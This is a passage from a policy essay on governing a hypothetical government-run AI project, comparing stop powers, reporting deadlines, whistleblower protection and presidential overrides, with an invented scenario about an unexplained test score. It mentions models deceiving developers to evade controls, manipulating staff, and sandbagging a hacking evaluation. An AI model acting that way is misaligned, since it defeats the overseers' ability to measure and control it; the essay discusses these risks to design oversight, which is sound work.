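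Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause. That follows from the standard she sets, but a government that started a project to beat a rival might weaken the standard rather than accept a long pause. A licence with conditions, such as a limit on which systems the model can reach, would be easier to keep in force than a pause.

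The overseer could instead have only the power to stop work that has already begun. The SAFE AI Act would let the government halt models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that another House proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Such a power does not burden the project until it is used, but its weakness is that the threshold for using it can be too high. At Savannah River, DOE's safety office could order a shutdown only for a "clear and present danger", and it never did.

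The proposals also differ on the burden of proof, which may matter more than the form of the overseer's power. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the commerce secretary to show that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, while Hastings-Woodhouse's rules would require the builders to show that it is safe to continue. When nobody understands a test result, neither side can prove its case, so work would continue under the Act and stop under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules.

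Employees could also have the authority to stop work. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately, much as workers at Toyota's factories can stop the production line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. She accepts that a saboteur could abuse this, but the delay would be short because someone senior would review the case. The person who carries out the halt would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

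### What the project must report, and how fast

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require companies to report four kinds of "critical safety incident": theft of a model or unauthorised access to it, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. These categories are sensible, but someone has to recognise an incident before reporting it. The missed prediction at P-Reactor would not have fitted any similar list, because it was a discrepancy with no known cause. A state project would also need to require staff to report any large error in predicting what a model will do, even when the result looks harmless.

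Hastings-Woodhouse would also require reports at fixed intervals, as well as whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list or the project scales up training by a set amount. In 2025, OpenAI's rules called for new tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubled. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's was a sixfold increase.

Existing and proposed deadlines range from an hour to two weeks:

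| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse, after an employee halts training | A written justification within the hour, then the board within several more hours |
| California's 2025 law on advanced AI | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | 72 hours for a verifier to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary |

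Seventy-two hours is too long if the next training run starts in two days. American intelligence agencies set up a system for urgent warnings, called CRITIC, in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system for a state AI project could send each report to the director and the overseer simultaneously, so that local managers could not hold it back, as they apparently did with incident reports at Savannah River.

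Reporting takes some staff time but does not stop training. Too many reports could cause reviewers to miss the important ones, though Naval Reactors coped by employing enough engineers to read even reports of minor faults such as blown fuses. Investigators would also need the computer logs. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve forensic records, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. For a secret project, the overseer could hold a second copy of the logs that managers cannot alter.

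### Protecting staff who object

Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that this did little for 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who warned in 2024 about dangers that were not illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

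Employees of federal contractors have broader protection under a law Congress passed for fiscal year 2013 and made permanent in 2016. The law covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that a warning about a future model would always meet this standard, because experts disagree so much about the risks. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. It is also unclear whether federal whistleblower law covers people who use an agency's internal dissent channel.

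California's 2025 law protects some of the safety staff at companies that build the most advanced models. The law is new, and the state has yet to settle important questions about how to apply it, according to Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*. At the federal level, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a June House draft included whistleblower protections. The summary of the FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, lists none.

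None of these laws lets an employee give classified findings to a newspaper. Going to the press worked for Casey Ruud at Hanford, but a secret project would instead need someone with clearance and independence to receive complaints. The NRC's procedure for differing professional opinions is a possible model. A three-person panel with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews each case, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let a surrogate argue the case so that the employee could stay anonymous. She would draw the panel from the project's internal auditors, but people chosen by the outside board would be less exposed to pressure from the director.

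The employee's clearance needs separate protection. A 2014 law forbids officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure, but appeals stay within the executive branch. A state AI project could promise that anyone who files a safety dissent will keep full pay for, say, two years, and could bar managers from suspending that person's clearance without the outside board's consent. John Gofman's professorship gave him similar security.

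This would take little money or time, but a spy could file a false dissent to keep his access. Managers could move the person to less sensitive work on full pay until the board decided, within a few days.

### Publishing hazards and paying for harm

A reasonable compromise would be for the overseer to write a short public notice of the hazard and how to avoid it, and for the project to object only to passages that would reveal a specific capability. If the project alone decided what to publish, it could classify a finding because it was embarrassing, as the AEC did, while an overseer with sole control might reveal something useful to a rival. A deadline of a few days for objections would keep the project from delaying the notice indefinitely.

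The Defense Department has a slower version of this. Its inspector general's findings go to Congress twice a year, and the public receives them within 60 days with the classified parts removed. That is fast enough for lessons about management, but too slow for people who need to protect a computer network. Publishing would hardly slow the project's work, though the public might object to what it learned.

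The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a related duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a general principle of liability does little until someone turns it into a workable standard.

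Legal liability would be a weaker check on a state AI project than on a private one. Courts have protected the federal government from suits over its policy decisions, and contractors would probably demand indemnity, as they did at the weapons plants. Congress could instead create a compensation fund that presumes the project caused certain kinds of harm, and pay claims from the project's budget instead of general taxes. A fund would not slow the work directly, but it might not deter carelessness in a project with an almost unlimited budget.

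### Who may override a stop

If the project's director could override the overseer's order to stop, the overseer could only advise. At Baikonur, General Gerchik could not enforce the safety rules because the marshal in charge of the test outranked him.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president halt training alone but would give the board the final decision on whether to resume it. This is the safest arrangement in theory, but a president who believed that a rival was about to win might refuse to accept it. Harris and Harris's comparison with nuclear weapons does not solve this problem, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone.

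A more durable rule might let the president override a stop personally, in writing and for a limited time. The July version of the FRONTIER Act already requires stop orders to state their basis, expire after a fixed period and go to Congress. An override could meet the same requirements and also include the board's reasons for stopping. The process could take less than a day, so it would cause little delay in an emergency.

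A written record would prevent the president from later saying that nobody had told him of the danger, which the head of the AEC could say about Savannah River. It would not guarantee restraint, because the congressional committee that received it might want the project to go faster, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy often did with nuclear power.

### An unexplained test result

In this invented example, a state AI project has been training a model for two months. At 9 a.m. on Thursday, it plans to extend the run and double the computing power used so far. At 9 a.m. on the Tuesday before, an evaluator tests how well the model can break into practice computer networks. The model succeeds on 31 percent of the tasks, although an earlier, smaller model succeeded on 50 percent and engineers had predicted 60 to 70 percent for this one.

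Nobody knows what caused the result. The test software may be broken, training may have damaged the model's ability to break into networks, or the model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Like the missed prediction at P-Reactor, the result looks harmless, because a model that is bad at breaking into networks seems less dangerous.

In both versions below, the overseer is a five-member board with security-cleared staff on site and its own computers. The project must tell the board within four hours when a result differs greatly from the prediction. The two versions differ only in the board's authority.

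| Hour | Advisory board | Board with stop authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator sees the low score and repeats the test | The same |
| 3 | The second score is 33 percent, and the evaluator reports it to the director and the board's staff | The same |
| 6 | Engineers suspect the test software; the board's staff begin their own tests | The same |
| 20 | The staff find no software fault. After brief extra training on similar tasks, the model scores 68 percent | The same |
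| 24 | The board recommends a three-day delay | The board orders a three-day delay |
| 30 | Engineers tell the director that the extra training simply taught the model the skill | They tell the board the same thing, and it asks for evidence |
| 40 | The director rejects the recommendation in writing because a rival is close | The director asks the president to override the stop for the same reason, and the president declines |
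| 48 | The extended run begins | The model stays in storage while tests continue |
| 96 | The board's staff finish their tests on a model that is already out of date | The stop expires unless the board finds new grounds to renew it |

The advisory board found the problem just as quickly, and under a more cautious director it would have achieved the same delay. Its weakness is that everything after hour 24 depends on the director. Congress might read his written refusal and object, but by then the larger model would be in training.

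The board with authority to stop the run could fail in other ways. The tests might still be inconclusive after three days, and its members might let the run go ahead because they could not justify another delay. A different president might have overridden them. The stop also applies only to the extended run, so it would not help if staff were already using the current model elsewhere or someone had stolen a copy.

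The authority to stop work may even make the first report less likely. An evaluator who knows that a report could halt a colleague's work has a reason to blame a bad result on the software and say nothing. At Mayak in 1968, a supervisor died while trying to correct a mistake before his managers found out. The board would therefore need to receive test results automatically, without relying on someone to send them.

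If the cause turned out to be a software fault after all, the stop would have wasted three days. If results like this appeared once a month and each led to a three-day stop, the project would lose 36 days a year, about a tenth of its time. The loss would fall to about 7 days if the board's staff could explain four out of five of them before the next run was due. Good technical staff and spare computers would therefore greatly reduce the time lost when the board uses its stop authority.

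### Objections

Some critics expect companies or politicians to capture any AI regulator. Rasser replies that the current system is already captured, because without a structured institution, one company's untested claims can decide what happens to another. He concludes that the aim should be an agency better protected from capture than the current system. But companies will also try to shape the law that creates the agency. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress could make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model from being released. The FRONTIER Act has another weak point, which is that developers would hire their own verifiers, though Congress's audit agency would report each year on how independent those verifiers are.

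In a state AI project, the greater danger would be that the government itself would capture the overseers. Rasser's reply is less convincing there, because the president who appointed the overseers would also want the project to succeed. Staggered terms and a limit on how many overseers can belong to one party would help, but the DNFSB had a party limit and still lost its members.

A second objection is that every overseer is another person who could leak secrets. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies, so the concern is serious. But a board with a few dozen staff would add little risk to a project that employs thousands. The best-known Manhattan Project spy, Klaus Fuchs, was one of its own physicists. Oversight might also improve security. Harris and Harris report that executives at some AI companies shut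 down researchers' calls for better protection against spies. An independent board would have given those researchers somewhere else to take their warnings.

The objection that delay could let a rival win is the hardest to answer, because nobody can know in advance how close the race will be. A three-day stop would matter only in an extremely close race, but a pause of many months, which Hastings-Woodhouse thinks may be necessary, could give away a real lead. Harris and Harris partly answer the objection by arguing that the United States has no lead to lose until the companies are secure, because China can steal whatever the companies build. If so, protecting the models would do more to preserve a lead than skipping safety reviews. They also warn that China is a genuine competitor even without spying, so good security would remove only some of the pressure.

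Finally, the government could decide not to run such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on this but warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving the work to companies. A single project would also concentrate power and leave fewer experts outside it. If the government only regulated AI, it would have less reason to excuse its own mistakes, and researchers who objected could find work elsewhere.

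Private companies race each other too, and many people do not trust them to regulate themselves. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Many people in the industry also want the government involved, but not necessarily in building AI itself. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Congressman George Whitesides. An international agreement to pace development would reduce race pressure directly, which no safety board can do, but it would need a way to verify that rivals were complying.
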